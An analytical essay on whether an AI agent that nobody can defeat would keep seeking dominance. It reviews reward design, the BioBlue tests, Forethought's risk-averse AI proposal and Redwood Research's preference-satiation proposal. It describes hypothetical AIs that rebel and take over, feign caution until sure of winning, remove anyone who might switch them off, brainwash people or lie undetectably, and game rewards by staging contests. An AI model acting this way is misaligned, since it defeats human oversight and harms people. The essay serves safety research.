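The leaders who behaved well in Maner and Mead's experiments were secure because someone above them had told them so. Hobbes similarly has ordinary people relieve their fear by submitting to a sovereign strong enough to protect them from one another. The sovereign has nobody above it to give the same assurance. Neither would an agent that had defeated everyone, so it would have to rely on its own estimate of its safety.

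A record of victories wouldn't be enough to make the agent certain of winning. Suppose it starts out treating every possible chance of losing as equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then puts its chance of losing the next contest at 1 / (n + 2) after n wins in a row. That is 1% after 98 wins, 0.1% after 998 and 0.01% after 9,998, and it never reaches zero. By this rule, each victory weakens the motive to expand out of fear. But the rule assumes that future contests will resemble past ones, and the agent's record may be a poor guide to its chances against a kind of rival it has never met.

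Such a rival could appear later, since someone not yet born might invent a weapon that could defeat the agent. If the agent puts this risk at 0.01% per period, it would give up at most about one period's reward to prevent it if it discounts the future by 1% per period, but about 91 periods' reward if it discounts by 0.1%. The more patient agent would have a strong reason to watch everyone who might develop such a weapon, or to stop them from doing research. This wouldn't require more territory, but the people under surveillance might see little difference between the agent's fear and a love of domination.

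A harder case is an artificial agent that copies itself or designs a more capable successor. It would then face agents about as strong as itself or stronger, which brings back the equality that Hobbes thought made people afraid. Whether they would be a threat depends on their goals. If an agent wants ten paperclips to exist, its copies all want the same thing, and any of them can make the paperclips. But copies that inherit a drive for dominance would each want the top position for themselves. An agent that foresaw this might refuse to copy itself, or might withhold information from its copies and keep them apart, as Maner and Mead's insecure leaders did with their skilled subordinates. It could also remove the drive from its copies before running them, if it knew how.

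The agent could also misjudge its rivals, its memory could be corrupted, or a fault could change its goals without its noticing. More victories wouldn't reduce these risks, and a larger empire would have more parts that could fail, so an agent that feared only its own errors would have little reason to conquer anyone. It might still want a great deal of land and energy for backups and repeated checks, which could leave less for everyone else even if it had no wish to rule them.

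## Would an artificial agent have the limits that animals and people have?

Animals and people need sleep and grow old, even if they win every fight. Limits like these restrain their drive for dominance, or at least what they can do about it. An artificial agent would have some of these limits because of how learning systems work, but would have others only if a designer added them.

| Limit | Effect in animals and people | Would a machine have it? |
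| --- | --- | --- |
| Hormone clearance | Ends the rise in testosterone after a win | Only by design |
| Habituation | Weakens the response to a success that keeps recurring | By default in what it learns from a win; only by design in how much it wants the next one |
| Fatigue and injury | Restrict how often an animal can fight | Fatigue not at all; damage by default, though backups make it easy to repair |
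| Ageing and death | End every reign | Not at all, unless someone sets an end date |
| Rivals of similar strength | Make losing possible | By default at first, but an unchallengeable agent has none |
| Other drives | Take time away from contests | Only by design |

The body constantly breaks down testosterone, so the rise after a victory ends unless something renews it. A number in a computer's memory stays the same until a program changes it, so if engineers gave a machine a drive that grew with each victory and wrote nothing to reduce it, the drive would never fall. They could add decay with one line of code that cuts the drive by a fifth each day. Neural networks do lose what they have learned, but mainly when training on a new task overwrites it. An idle network forgets nothing, so an agent without rivals could stay as keen to fight as it was when it beat the last one.

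Habituation is partly built into the way many agents learn. In a common form of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, the agent estimates how much reward to expect and changes its behaviour in proportion to the difference between that estimate and the reward it gets. Suppose each victory earns a reward of 1, the estimate starts at 0, and each victory closes a tenth of the gap. The first victory exceeds the estimate by 1, the second by 0.9, and the fifty-first by about 0.005. By then the agent learns almost nothing from winning, and its habit of fighting stops getting stronger. But the fifty-first victory still earns a reward of 1, and an agent that plans ahead will seek it as readily as the first. For the agent to lose interest, a designer would have to make the reward depend on improvement, as Dubey and colleagues did with part of their reward function.

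Programs don't get tired, and engineers can run many copies of one at once. In the accumulation formula, with a gain of 0.1 per victory and a decay of 0.2, an agent limited to ten victories per period has a drive of at most 5. If a thousand copies each won ten contests per period, and all their victories added to one shared drive, it would level off at 5,000. The thousandth contest would take about as much electricity and computing hardware as the first, whereas a tired animal finds each further fight harder. An opponent might destroy some of the agent's hardware, but an agent with backups elsewhere could carry on.

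Ageing matters most if the drive decays slowly. With a gain of 0.1, a decay of 0.01 and one victory a year, a ruler's drive would reach 2.6 after a reign of thirty years. An agent that lasted three hundred years would reach 9.5, close to the ceiling of 10. If human drives decay that slowly, rulers die long before their ambitions would level off. Diocletian abdicated only after a serious illness, and nothing similar would prompt a machine to retire.

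Whether an agent has rivals of similar strength depends mostly on its surroundings. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) considers how to give good motives to a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general artificial intelligence that learns the way the brain does. He expects that if one group builds such a system, others will follow within a year or two at most, and perhaps within months. An early system would probably have rivals, then. But he also thinks a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could take power from humanity if it wanted to. If one got far enough ahead, it could also stop the others from catching up.

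An animal that fought all day would starve. A machine has only the drives that its designers or its training give it, and if dominance were the only one, nothing else would compete for its time. Other drives would restrain a machine less than an animal, because some copies of it could pursue them while others kept fighting. A drive that conflicted with domination itself, such as care for the people the agent would have to subdue, would restrain it more.

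### Where a drive for dominance could come from

The missing limits matter only if the machine has a drive for dominance, or something that makes it act as if it did. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), neuroscientist Anthony Zador and computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't bring such a drive. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and say the goal has to come from somewhere else. People connect intelligence with domination because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. AI never went through natural selection, so it didn't need to evolve a survival instinct, and it can serve whatever goals people give it.

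Zador and LeCun's best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Both sexes belong to one of the most intelligent species, so intelligence can't explain the difference. They conclude that seeking dominance is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

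This is a good argument against expecting the drive to appear automatically, but a machine could acquire it in other ways. Engineers who train agents against one another and keep the winners are applying a kind of selection. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which includes many examples of people competing. An agent could also seek power as a means to almost any other goal.

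Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* builds on that last possibility. It uses a measure that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions could affect what it later observes. Many researchers now use the later state of the world instead of the agent's observations:

empowerment = the largest possible value of I(actions; later state)

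Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach any of 8 rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, one that can reach 16 has 4, and one confined to a single room has none. According to Cannell, simulated agents that maximize approximations of this quantity move to the centre of mazes, use keys and escape from predators. Other people control much of what happens, so influencing them also raises an agent's empowerment. He therefore treats the desires for power, status and influence as results of one general drive.

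An agent with this drive would not value winning for its own sake. If it already controlled a subject, beating him again would give it no new options, and setting him free first would remove some. But it would also have no obvious reason to stop expanding. Each doubling of its options adds one bit, so going from a thousand to two thousand is worth as much as going from a million to two million. An observer would see conquests that kept getting bigger, as with a moving setpoint, even though the agent's goal had not changed.

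Cannell proposes building an AI that maximizes people's empowerment instead of its own. In an experiment he cites by Franzmeyer and colleagues, a simulated assistant helped another agent by opening a door, without knowing what that agent wanted. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it also moved out of the way so that the other agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the way, because the tunnel offered few options. An agent can therefore impose its will on others without a drive for dominance.

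Byrnes agrees that status-seeking comes from something simpler, but he disagrees about what. He thinks status is too abstract for genes to specify as a goal, because a brain learns its concepts from scratch and the pattern of activity that will mean "Jun thinks highly of me" isn't fixed in advance. Genes can only specify reactions to simpler things, such as signs of how another person feels. He also objects that if people sought status only because it is useful, it would be hard to explain why some care about it much more than others, partly for genetic reasons. This isn't decisive, since genes could also affect how easily people gain status, and so how much it is worth pursuing.

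### Language models that compete

*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compared ordinary debates between language models with debates in which the models competed to avoid elimination. When competing, they boasted more, used more inflammatory language and became more aggressive. Unless a prompt explicitly told them to compete, they showed hardly any competitiveness beyond a little boasting. Among ten leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most competitive and ChatGPT-4o probably the least. The paper concludes that a model's general ability doesn't predict how competitive it will be, as Zador and LeCun would expect. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also at the top of a public ranking of models at the time.

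These comparisons show an effect of competition, not of victory. They don't show whether a model that is ahead presses on or eases off.

Aggression also seems to help models win. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), simulated debaters that behaved toxically won 60–61% of their debates with Llama, 61–64% with GPT-OSS and 74–75% with Mistral. If developers rewarded such agents for each win, they would probably reinforce some aggression. There is less reason to expect that aggression to keep growing, because the degree of toxicity made no significant difference to the win rate for Llama and Mistral, and GPT-OSS agents won less often with moderate or heavy toxicity than with mild toxicity or none. The study did not test whether winning makes agents more aggressive.

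*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) classified the strategies that language models used in repeated games, where players choose whether to cooperate. About 34% of GPT-4o's play matched "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a move after a good result and changing it after a bad one. Another 26% matched unconditional cooperation and 10% unconditional defection, the lowest share of defection among the models tested. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, a win-stay, lose-shift player who once defects against an unconditional cooperator will keep defecting for the rest of the game, but repeated success doesn't make the player more eager. The models defected unconditionally most often when the game was in Arabic and were relatively cooperative in French and Chinese, which suggests that much of their behaviour was a response to the prompt rather than the expression of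 a stable drive.

Researchers could isolate the effect of winning more easily in a language model than in a mouse, because they can write the model's history themselves. They could tell identical copies of a model that they had won 0, 1, 10 or 100 debates, and let each choose between stopping and holding another debate with nothing at stake. If copies with longer winning records chose to continue more often, winning would have strengthened their motive to compete. If they stopped more often, it would have satisfied that motive. The effect would end once the record was no longer in the text the model was reading, unless developers also trained the model on its victories, which would change the network itself. The result might also differ between generations of models, and developers have since replaced several of the models in these studies.

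### Which human drives to copy

Byrnes doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to acquire good motives on its own. He describes its reward function as a slot in the source code that programmers can fill with whatever they want. He looks to human social instincts for ideas because they sometimes produce compassion, helpfulness and respect for norms. In his account, which of four social rewards a person feels depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

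| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The other person's feelings in general | Sympathy Reward: pleasure when they are happy, displeasure when they suffer | Schadenfreude Reward: pleasure when they suffer |
| The other person's feelings while thinking about oneself | Approval Reward: pleasure when they think well of one | Provocation Reward: pleasure in picking fights |

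Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself, because an AI that cared only about people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and drug them. Approval Reward would restrain the AI by giving it pride in its character and respect for what people want.

He would probably leave out the two rewards for enmity, which a designer could do by setting the agent to regard everyone as a friend. An agent without spite could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victim. His main doubt is that removing a major human emotion altogether might disrupt the mechanism, which depends on the agent briefly simulating other people's feelings. Designers might therefore have to keep spite at a very low level, perhaps only during training, or find some other solution.

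Provocation Reward is the part most relevant to an agent that never loses, because it could give the agent a reason to start fights it was certain to win. Byrnes believes that people have a separate "drive to feel feared", which is the closest thing on his list to a drive for dominance, and he sees no use for it in AI alignment. An agent built on his advice would have no motive to coerce people as an end in itself, but it would still want admiration, like people with a strong prestige motive.

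### Good conduct without equals

An agent that no one could challenge could still do great harm if it wanted admiration. Byrnes explores this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, who represent two sides of his own thinking. The pessimist says that a superintelligence seeking admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could feel far more adulation than any human can now.

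A dictator can force people to applaud but can't be sure they mean it, whereas this agent could make them mean it. Approval Reward responds to what other people seem to feel, so adoration the agent had implanted could be as rewarding as adoration it had earned. Even an agent with a fixed target might implant adoration if that was the easiest way to reach the target. An agent without a target would have no reason to stop, because it could keep increasing its admirers' capacity for adoration.

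The pessimist thinks honesty might collapse too. Byrnes says that when he feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. This restrains him because he really could be caught. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would hold it back. On this view, the desire for approval produces cooperation only among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another.

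The optimist answers that the desire for approval also makes people proud of being a certain kind of person. Some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and people don't try to win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught even in lies that people wouldn't particularly mind. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it, as long as he is confident he is right. Pride in being honest explains this better than fear of disapproval. The difference matters because a ruthless AI that merely feared discovery would wait until it had a very good plan.

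The pessimist doubts that pride can last without real experiences of approval and shame, since people's behavior deteriorates when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, and suggests that if people do need occasional contact with reality, designers might find and adjust whatever causes that need. Byrnes himself concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme imbalances of power, but that "it's not automatic" and they arise only in a certain kind of setup.

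Byrnes describes two ways an agent could come to take pride in a virtue. It could adopt whatever the people it admires approve of. But they would sometimes approve when the agent had not been honest, so it might learn to seem honest and end up with an ordinary status drive, willing to lie and cheat for approval. Or its pride could grow out of something it enjoys for its own sake, as when a man who loves wine comes to admire other wine lovers and then takes pride in being a connoisseur himself. Byrnes hopes that an agent with an innate dislike of confusion would similarly come to take pride in honesty and clear explanation. He is still unsure how this works in people, and he says the ideas need much more scrutiny.

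If he is right, the agent's pride would depend much less on people's reactions, so it would gain little from brainwashing them. But the evidence is thin on both sides. Lee is a doubtful example, because he kept a cabinet post long after he stepped down as prime minister, and even the optimist concedes that Lee's power wasn't absolute. Byrnes has to live among equals, so his observations about his own honesty may not apply to an agent that doesn't.

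### Three ways to reward dominance

A designer who did include a drive for dominance could give the agent a reward of 1 for each victory, for each place it gains in a ranking, or for each period it spends in first place. An agent in tenth place might behave much the same under all three rules, because it would have to beat others to move up. The rules have different effects once the agent is first and nobody challenges it.

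Suppose each period of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99. The agent can either stay in first place without contests or stage them, letting a rival overtake it in one period and beating that rival in the next.

| Reward function | Total if the agent stays quiet | Total if it stages contests forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per victory | 0 | About 50 |
| 1 per place gained, with no penalty for falling | 0 | About 50 |
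| 1 per place gained, minus 1 per place lost | 0 | About −0.5 |
| 1 per period in first place | 100 | About 50 |

An agent rewarded for each victory has a reason to stage contests, even though every win brings the same reward and its desire to win never grows. It could do this without giving up first place, because beating a subordinate would count as a victory. A human ruler who arranged revolts for the pleasure of crushing them might lose one, but an agent that nobody can defeat runs no such risk, and fatigue wouldn't stop it.

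An agent rewarded for gaining rank stops collecting reward at the top only if falling is penalized as much as rising is rewarded. Otherwise it could lose places on purpose and be rewarded for regaining them. A similar penalty keeps Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals from making themselves hungry in order to enjoy eating. The designer also has to decide how to measure rank. If rank is the number of others below the agent, being first among a thousand is better than being first among ten, so the agent would have a reason to recruit subordinates or manufacture them.

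An agent rewarded for holding first place would keep receiving that reward for as long as it stayed there. It would have no reason to stage contests, which would halve its total reward, and it might leave everyone alone for centuries. But losing first place would end the reward, so the agent would have a strong motive to remove threats, including anyone who might switch it off.

### Would people count as rivals?

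How any of these rules affects people depends on whether the agent treats them as opponents. Byrnes discusses a similar question about which beings an agent would sympathize with. He thinks people have innate detectors for faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch that trigger social feelings. These detectors respond reliably to family members and not at all to bacteria, and their response to flies varies from person to person. He also speculates that realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the Near East until around 1300–800 BC, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols.

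People don't feel victorious over the bacteria they wash off their hands. An agent far more capable than people might likewise take no pleasure in making them submit. People would still not be safe, because the agent would probably feel no sympathy for them either and might remove them for being in the way.

Byrnes suggests that designers use existing technology for recognizing speech and similar signals to make the agent respond to people in particular. If the agent also had a drive for dominance, the same detectors could mark people as potential opponents. A designer who wants the agent to care about people has another reason, then, to leave that drive out.

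The value of beating a person would also depend on whether the reward varies with the opponent's strength. Under a rule like the Elo system in chess, a vastly superior agent would get almost no reward from beating people and would gain more by finding or building other machines to compete against. If every victory brought the same reward, people would be ideal opponents, since there are billions of them and they would be easy to beat. Simulated opponents might take even less effort. If they triggered the agent's detectors, as a teddy bear can trigger a person's sympathy, the agent could win contests inside its own computers without involving anyone else.

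## Can a drive for dominance be built so that it stops?

Engineers who couldn't leave a dominance drive out of a machine might try to make the drive satisfiable. They could set a target in the reward function, above which more deference adds no reward, or make each further gain add less reward than the one before. They could also find something easy to provide that satisfies the agent, and supply it for as long as the agent behaves. No one seems to have tested any of these methods on a dominance drive. The closest evidence comes from tests with other quantities, and the most detailed arguments come from two 2026 proposals about AIs that people could still stop.

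### Keeping a quantity at a level

If reward depends on the distance from a setpoint, an agent that has reached the setpoint gains nothing by seeking more dominance. But it may do so anyway, because a reward function describes what would be best for the agent, not what it will do.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep to a target described to them in text. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, and ran each model ten times on every task, with 100 steps per run. In the simplest task, the model chose how many potatoes to eat to keep a bodily level near its target, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Each unit eaten earned one point. If the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the gap. At each step it could see its level, its points and all its past actions.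 Both models mostly succeeded, and they were able to eat nothing when the level was too high.

Another task had two such levels, each with its own target and neither affecting the other. Both models sometimes drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began overshooting one and finished 227 above a target of 100. In another run, it raised the amount it chose by five at almost every step. By step 99 it was choosing 325 units, which earned 325 points, but the penalty for the excess was nearly 110,000. The model was losing heavily by the only score it had, so it wasn't exploiting a loophole in the scoring.

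Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates, but they report that some runs succeeded to the end and that many went well for tens of steps before anything went wrong. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that once a model starts to behave like a runaway optimiser, it usually doesn't recover.

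They suggest several causes but haven't tested them. A model may continue the pattern of its own recent choices instead of responding to the current level. Each large helping would then make another more likely, as in a ratchet, without any growing desire. Developers may also train models on a simple sum of several scores. A high enough total on one score can make up for neglecting the others, so the model learns no reason to balance them.

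Nobody trained these models to keep to the targets, which appeared only in their input. The results therefore show that a model can understand a target and still drift away from it, but they don't show whether a model trained with a setpoint would drift. Larger or newer models may also do better, but the problem began with only two targets, and a useful agent would have many more.

Drift matters more in an agent that nobody can defeat, because nobody could correct it. If such an agent has a 0.1% chance each year of permanently abandoning its target, the chance that it has done so is about 10% after a century and 63% after a thousand years.

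A target also limits how much deference the agent wants, but not how it gets it. If a designer sets the target at ten acts of deference a day, the agent leaves people alone while they supply ten. On a day when they supply six, it has a reason to force four more. If the drive is for deference that people give unwillingly, the agent has to coerce someone every day to stay satisfied.

### Gains that are worth less and less

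A preference can also become easier to satisfy without having a target. If a first million dollars would change someone's life and a tenth million would hardly matter, that person will refuse to take large risks to get more money. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes that companies train AIs to value resources such as money and computing power in this way. Forethought is concerned that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might rebel by escaping human control and trying to take over.

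Developers could pay the AI not to rebel, but the price might be enormous. A risk-neutral agent values a 50% chance of something at exactly half its value. If it thinks that it has a 50% chance of seizing the whole universe, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. The proposal avoids this by aiming for constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. An agent with this preference values wealth w, in dollars, at

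u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, having $40 is worth 0.33, $100 is worth 0.63 and $1,000 is worth 0.99995. No amount is worth more than 1. The agent prefers $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100, since half of 0.63 is only 0.32.

Now let the agent choose between rebelling and working for pay. If it rebels and fails, it has nothing. If it succeeds, it has the universe, which is worth almost exactly 1, so the value of rebelling is simply the chance of success, p. If q is the chance that the developers really pay the agent the x dollars they promised, cooperating is worth q × u(x). Cooperating is better when

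x > −ln(1 − p/q) / α

In Forethought's example, rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and the developers have a 51% chance of paying. The formula gives a total present value of about $394 for all future payments, or roughly 10 cents a day if the agent discounts the future by 10% a year. The table uses the same formula for an agent that is 99% sure the developers will pay.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
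| --- | --- |
| 50% | About $70 |
| 90% | About $240 |
| 98% | About $460 |
| 99% or more | No payment is enough |

The payments stay small until the agent is as sure of winning as it is of getting paid, and then no payment works. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might rebel for this reason. It hopes people would first make deals with weaker AIs, which would help align the stronger ones. An unchallengeable agent that knows its own strength is in the bottom row of the table unless it trusts people almost completely. If it were 99.9% sure of winning and 99.99% sure of payment, about $701 would be enough, but few agents would have grounds to trust anyone that much.

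### Why this formula and not another

A common alternative to CARA is to value wealth at its logarithm, which is one kind of constant *relative* risk aversion. An agent with logarithmic preferences refuses an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 when it has $1,000 but accepts it when it has $2,000, because the same loss matters less when it is richer. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 refuses the bet at any level of wealth.

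If an agent with logarithmic utility keeps winning and its victories bring wealth, it takes bigger and bigger risks without any change in its preferences, and an observer might think that success was making it greedier. A CARA agent's attitude to the next gamble doesn't change, however often it wins.

Forethought gives two further reasons for choosing CARA utility. First, it has an upper limit. Logarithmic utility has none, so if the possible winnings are large enough, an agent with logarithmic utility will rebel however much people offer it. Second, a CARA agent's wealth doesn't affect its choices, so trainers can tell whether it has chosen correctly without knowing how rich it thinks it is.

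The value of α matters too, because an agent with too high an α is so risk-averse that it may prefer a small theft that is almost certain to succeed over a larger wage that it isn't sure of getting. For example, an agent might have to choose between stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success and working for a 51% chance of receiving $394. With α = 0.01, the theft is worth 0.09 and the wage 0.50, so the agent works. With α = 0.1, the theft is worth 0.63 and the wage 0.51, so it steals. Developers have more room to lower α. At α = 0.000001, the payment in Forethought's example rises from $394 to $3.94 million, which they might still be able to afford for the work of a very capable AI.

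### Risk aversion in a drive for dominance

The formula can describe deference as well as money if w is the number of people who obey the agent. With α = 0.01, having 500 followers is worth 0.993, and the next one adds about 0.00007. Risk aversion makes an agent refuse gambles, but adding a follower is a gamble only if the attempt could fail. An agent that can't be defeated could be certain of gaining the 501st follower, and would take even this small gain if it had to give up nothing in return.

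The drive would stop if each conquest also brought a loss of utility that didn't shrink along with the gains. If the agent lost one ten-thousandth of a unit of utility for every person it subdued, it would stop at about 460 followers. A designer who wants the drive to end therefore needs to build in this loss as well as diminishing gains. Forethought hopes to avoid a similar effect with money, since a worker whose effort falls as it gets richer is less useful. It points out that diminishing value describes which gambles an agent accepts but doesn't determine how hard it will work for one more dollar.

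The formula has an upper limit but no lower one. If an agent counts having to obey others as negative dominance, a level of −500 is worth about −147, and a 1% chance of falling that far far outweighs everything it could gain by ruling the universe. Forethought illustrates this problem with an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and would give up an almost certain, unlimited supply of blue ones to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought argues that paying the AI helps, because it can use its wages to make a bad outcome slightly less bad, which is worth almost as much to it as preventing the outcome. But wages might not make up for a loss of rank. An agent with this preference could be cautious while it was weak and then, once it was dominant, watch everyone for the slightest sign of revolt. Most of that fear would go away if the lowest possible value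 were zero, so that the agent regarded being ruled as no worse than having no followers.

Wages suit an AI that wants money for something else, such as paperclips, but for an agent that wants to be obeyed, being paid to follow orders may be a defeat.

### Training for caution, and the objections to it

Forethought suggests several ways to train an AI to be risk-averse. Developers could describe the preference in the document that sets out how the AI should behave, or train the AI on stories about risk-averse AIs and on hypothetical choices. More ambitiously, they could offer it real lotteries, such as $4 for certain against a 50% chance of $10, reward the choice that fits the formula, and let the AI spend its winnings. They could also pay the AI during its ordinary training so that the highest-scoring behaviour is always the one a CARA agent would choose. Developers can easily check whether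 an AI has chosen the right lottery, but most other things they want from an AI are harder to check.

The hard part is making sure that caution learned on lotteries would hold when an AI had a chance to take over the world. Forethought recommends training an AI on prizes below $1,000 and testing it on prizes up to $100,000, but no safe test can offer a real chance to take over. Forethought cites early experiments on language models in which caution learned at low stakes carried over to astronomical ones "substantially (though imperfectly)". But those stakes were hypothetical, and an AI that wanted to rebel could pretend to be cautious until it had the chance. Forethought replies that caution may be quick to learn, so training could instil it before an AI understands its situation well enough to pretend. In one experiment it cites, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose risk-averse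 options.

Critics doubt that caution would carry over in an AI whose other goals had gone badly wrong. They also raise several other objections:

- A cautious AI might take the payments and wait until it was strong enough to be sure of winning. Defenders answer that the wait is useful if people spend it buying information and safety research from the AI.
- Reckless AIs would try to take over early and fail, and a failed takeover would convince the public of the danger far better than a confession in a laboratory. Defenders reply that an AI would only try if it had some chance of success, and that even a 1% chance is too high.
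- An AI that ran a large company or worked on a hard scientific problem would have to take risks. Forethought compares it to a trader at a hedge fund, who may be cautious with personal savings but takes risks with the fund's money because of the way the fund pays bonuses.
- Paying for good work requires someone who can recognise it, and safety research is hard to judge. Forethought suggests audits and late payment. If the AI had to wait five years, the $394 would become about $633.
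- Outsiders could buy an AI whose loyalty is so cheap. Forethought replies that a CARA agent cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size, so an outsider whom it trusts less can't win it over by offering more.

The first of these objections matters most for an agent that always wins. Each success would give it evidence of its own strength and so move it down the table towards the row where payments stop working. Risk aversion could delay this but not prevent it.

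### Paying for a cheap preference

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes satisfying a preference the AI already has instead of trying to shape a new one. It compares such preferences to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger does no harm in a society that feeds them. Similarly, an AI rewarded with scores in training might have come to want high scores, which gives it a reason to cheat if it can't get them any other way. Developers could give it the highest score after every task, unless they caught it undermining their control, and not use those scores to change the model they deploy.

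Developers would have to find out how much is enough to satisfy the AI. Redwood Research suggests offering it a choice, on a real task, between a guaranteed reward S and a lottery. The lottery gives a 99% chance of the thing the AI wants most among those the developers can easily provide, and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as an average score. The developers adjust S until the AI likes both options equally. If the best outcome in the lottery is worth 1 to the AI and the neutral one 0, S is then worth 0.99. From then on, the AI receives S for as long as it seems to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

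The developers can also use the 99% figure to estimate how safe the arrangement is. If the AI is 95% sure that they will keep their side of it, cooperation is worth 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, so the AI has no reason to seize control to satisfy its easily satisfied preference unless it thinks its chance of success is above 94%. However, an AI may treat an explicit lottery differently from its own chance of failing at something. If it tends to overestimate its abilities, it could rebel even when its real chance of success is too low to justify it.

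How easily developers can satisfy a drive for dominance depends on what the agent counts as dominance. If it enjoys beating any opponent, they could let it play a weak chess program after each task, which would take little computing time. If it wants only humans to submit, people would have to submit to it. Redwood Research doesn't discuss dominance, but its examples of preferences that are hard to satisfy include wanting to cause direct harm and wanting rewards that bring long-term power. Holding first place would also be hard to calibrate as a reward. An AI can win one game and lose the next, so developers can repeat a lottery over wins, but they can't honestly offer the same AI permanent rank in one experiment and withhold it in another.

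Redwood Research tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, with a charity donation as the certain payment. In two attempts, the model generally denied having any such preferences. That could be true, or the model may have inferred that its developers would disapprove of a different answer. One attempt was also badly designed, because the certain payment was at least as good as the lottery prize. The calibration remains a plan until someone finds a model that reveals an easily satisfied preference and tests that model on real tasks.

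Meeting the AI's easily satisfied preference would give its other goals more influence over its behaviour. If most of its misbehaviour comes from wanting high scores, this might make it more helpful. But Redwood Research says that if 90% of an AI's motives are easily satisfied and 10% are ambitious, satisfying the 90% would let the ambitious motives control its behaviour, although the AI would still risk losing what it was being given. Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts the same effect, because a well-fed agent in it gets more reward from closing a gap in rank than a starving one does. If dominance is the ambitious motive, supplying everything else the agent wants could make its drive for dominance more active.

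Redwood Research doesn't claim that this would hold back an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. An agent that no one can challenge doesn't need others to give it what it wants. If its only unintended motive were easy to satisfy, it could give itself high scores or easy victories and otherwise leave people alone. It might still want to protect its supply of them against every possible interruption, for the same reason that Bostrom's agent keeps checking its ten paperclips.

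### Would the drive stay satisfiable?

An agent built with a limited appetite could lose that limit through reasoning, further training or changes to its own program. Forethought argues that CARA would survive reasoning. A CARA agent's choices are consistent, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave it worse off. It also resists the common argument that a bet worth refusing once is worth taking many times. To judge several independent bets, a CARA agent in effect multiplies together one factor for each, and any bet it would refuse has a factor above 1. An even bet to win $110 or lose $100 has a factor of about 1.53. The product for a hundred such bets is far larger, so the agent dislikes the whole series even more than a single bet. But real AIs would only approximate the formula and might be less consistent.

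Training is a more serious threat because it changes an AI whether or not the AI sees a reason to change. Developers may find that a satisfied AI works less hard, as people sometimes do, and train it to work harder. Redwood Research warns that this could cause "hedonic adaptation", so that the old payment no longer satisfies the AI or matters less to it. Developers could then repeat the lotteries and adjust the payment. But if each round of training raised the necessary payment by a fifth, a payment that began at 10 cents would reach about $900 after fifty rounds. The developers' demand for effort would then be moving the setpoint. They might also decide that an unsatisfied AI is more productive and stop paying.

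Whether an agent would rewrite its own preferences depends on how it judges the change. Suppose it judges by its present preferences. A CARA agent considering risk neutrality would refuse, because its future self would accept gambles it now dislikes. An agent that gains nothing from acts of deference beyond a target of ten would also refuse to delete the target, if seeking more might make it lose the ten it already has.

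An agent that can't lose no longer has those reasons to keep its target. It faces no risky choices, so a cautious version and a reckless version of it would do the same things, and it has nothing to gain by protecting its caution. Deleting the target wouldn't endanger the ten acts of deference either. The agent would be indifferent between keeping the target and deleting it, and a trivial advantage, such as a slightly shorter program, could decide the matter. The exception is an agent that finds excess unpleasant. It would refuse to become one that collects a thousand bows a day, because by its present standard 990 of them are too many. But it would also have a reason to stop people from bowing when they want to.
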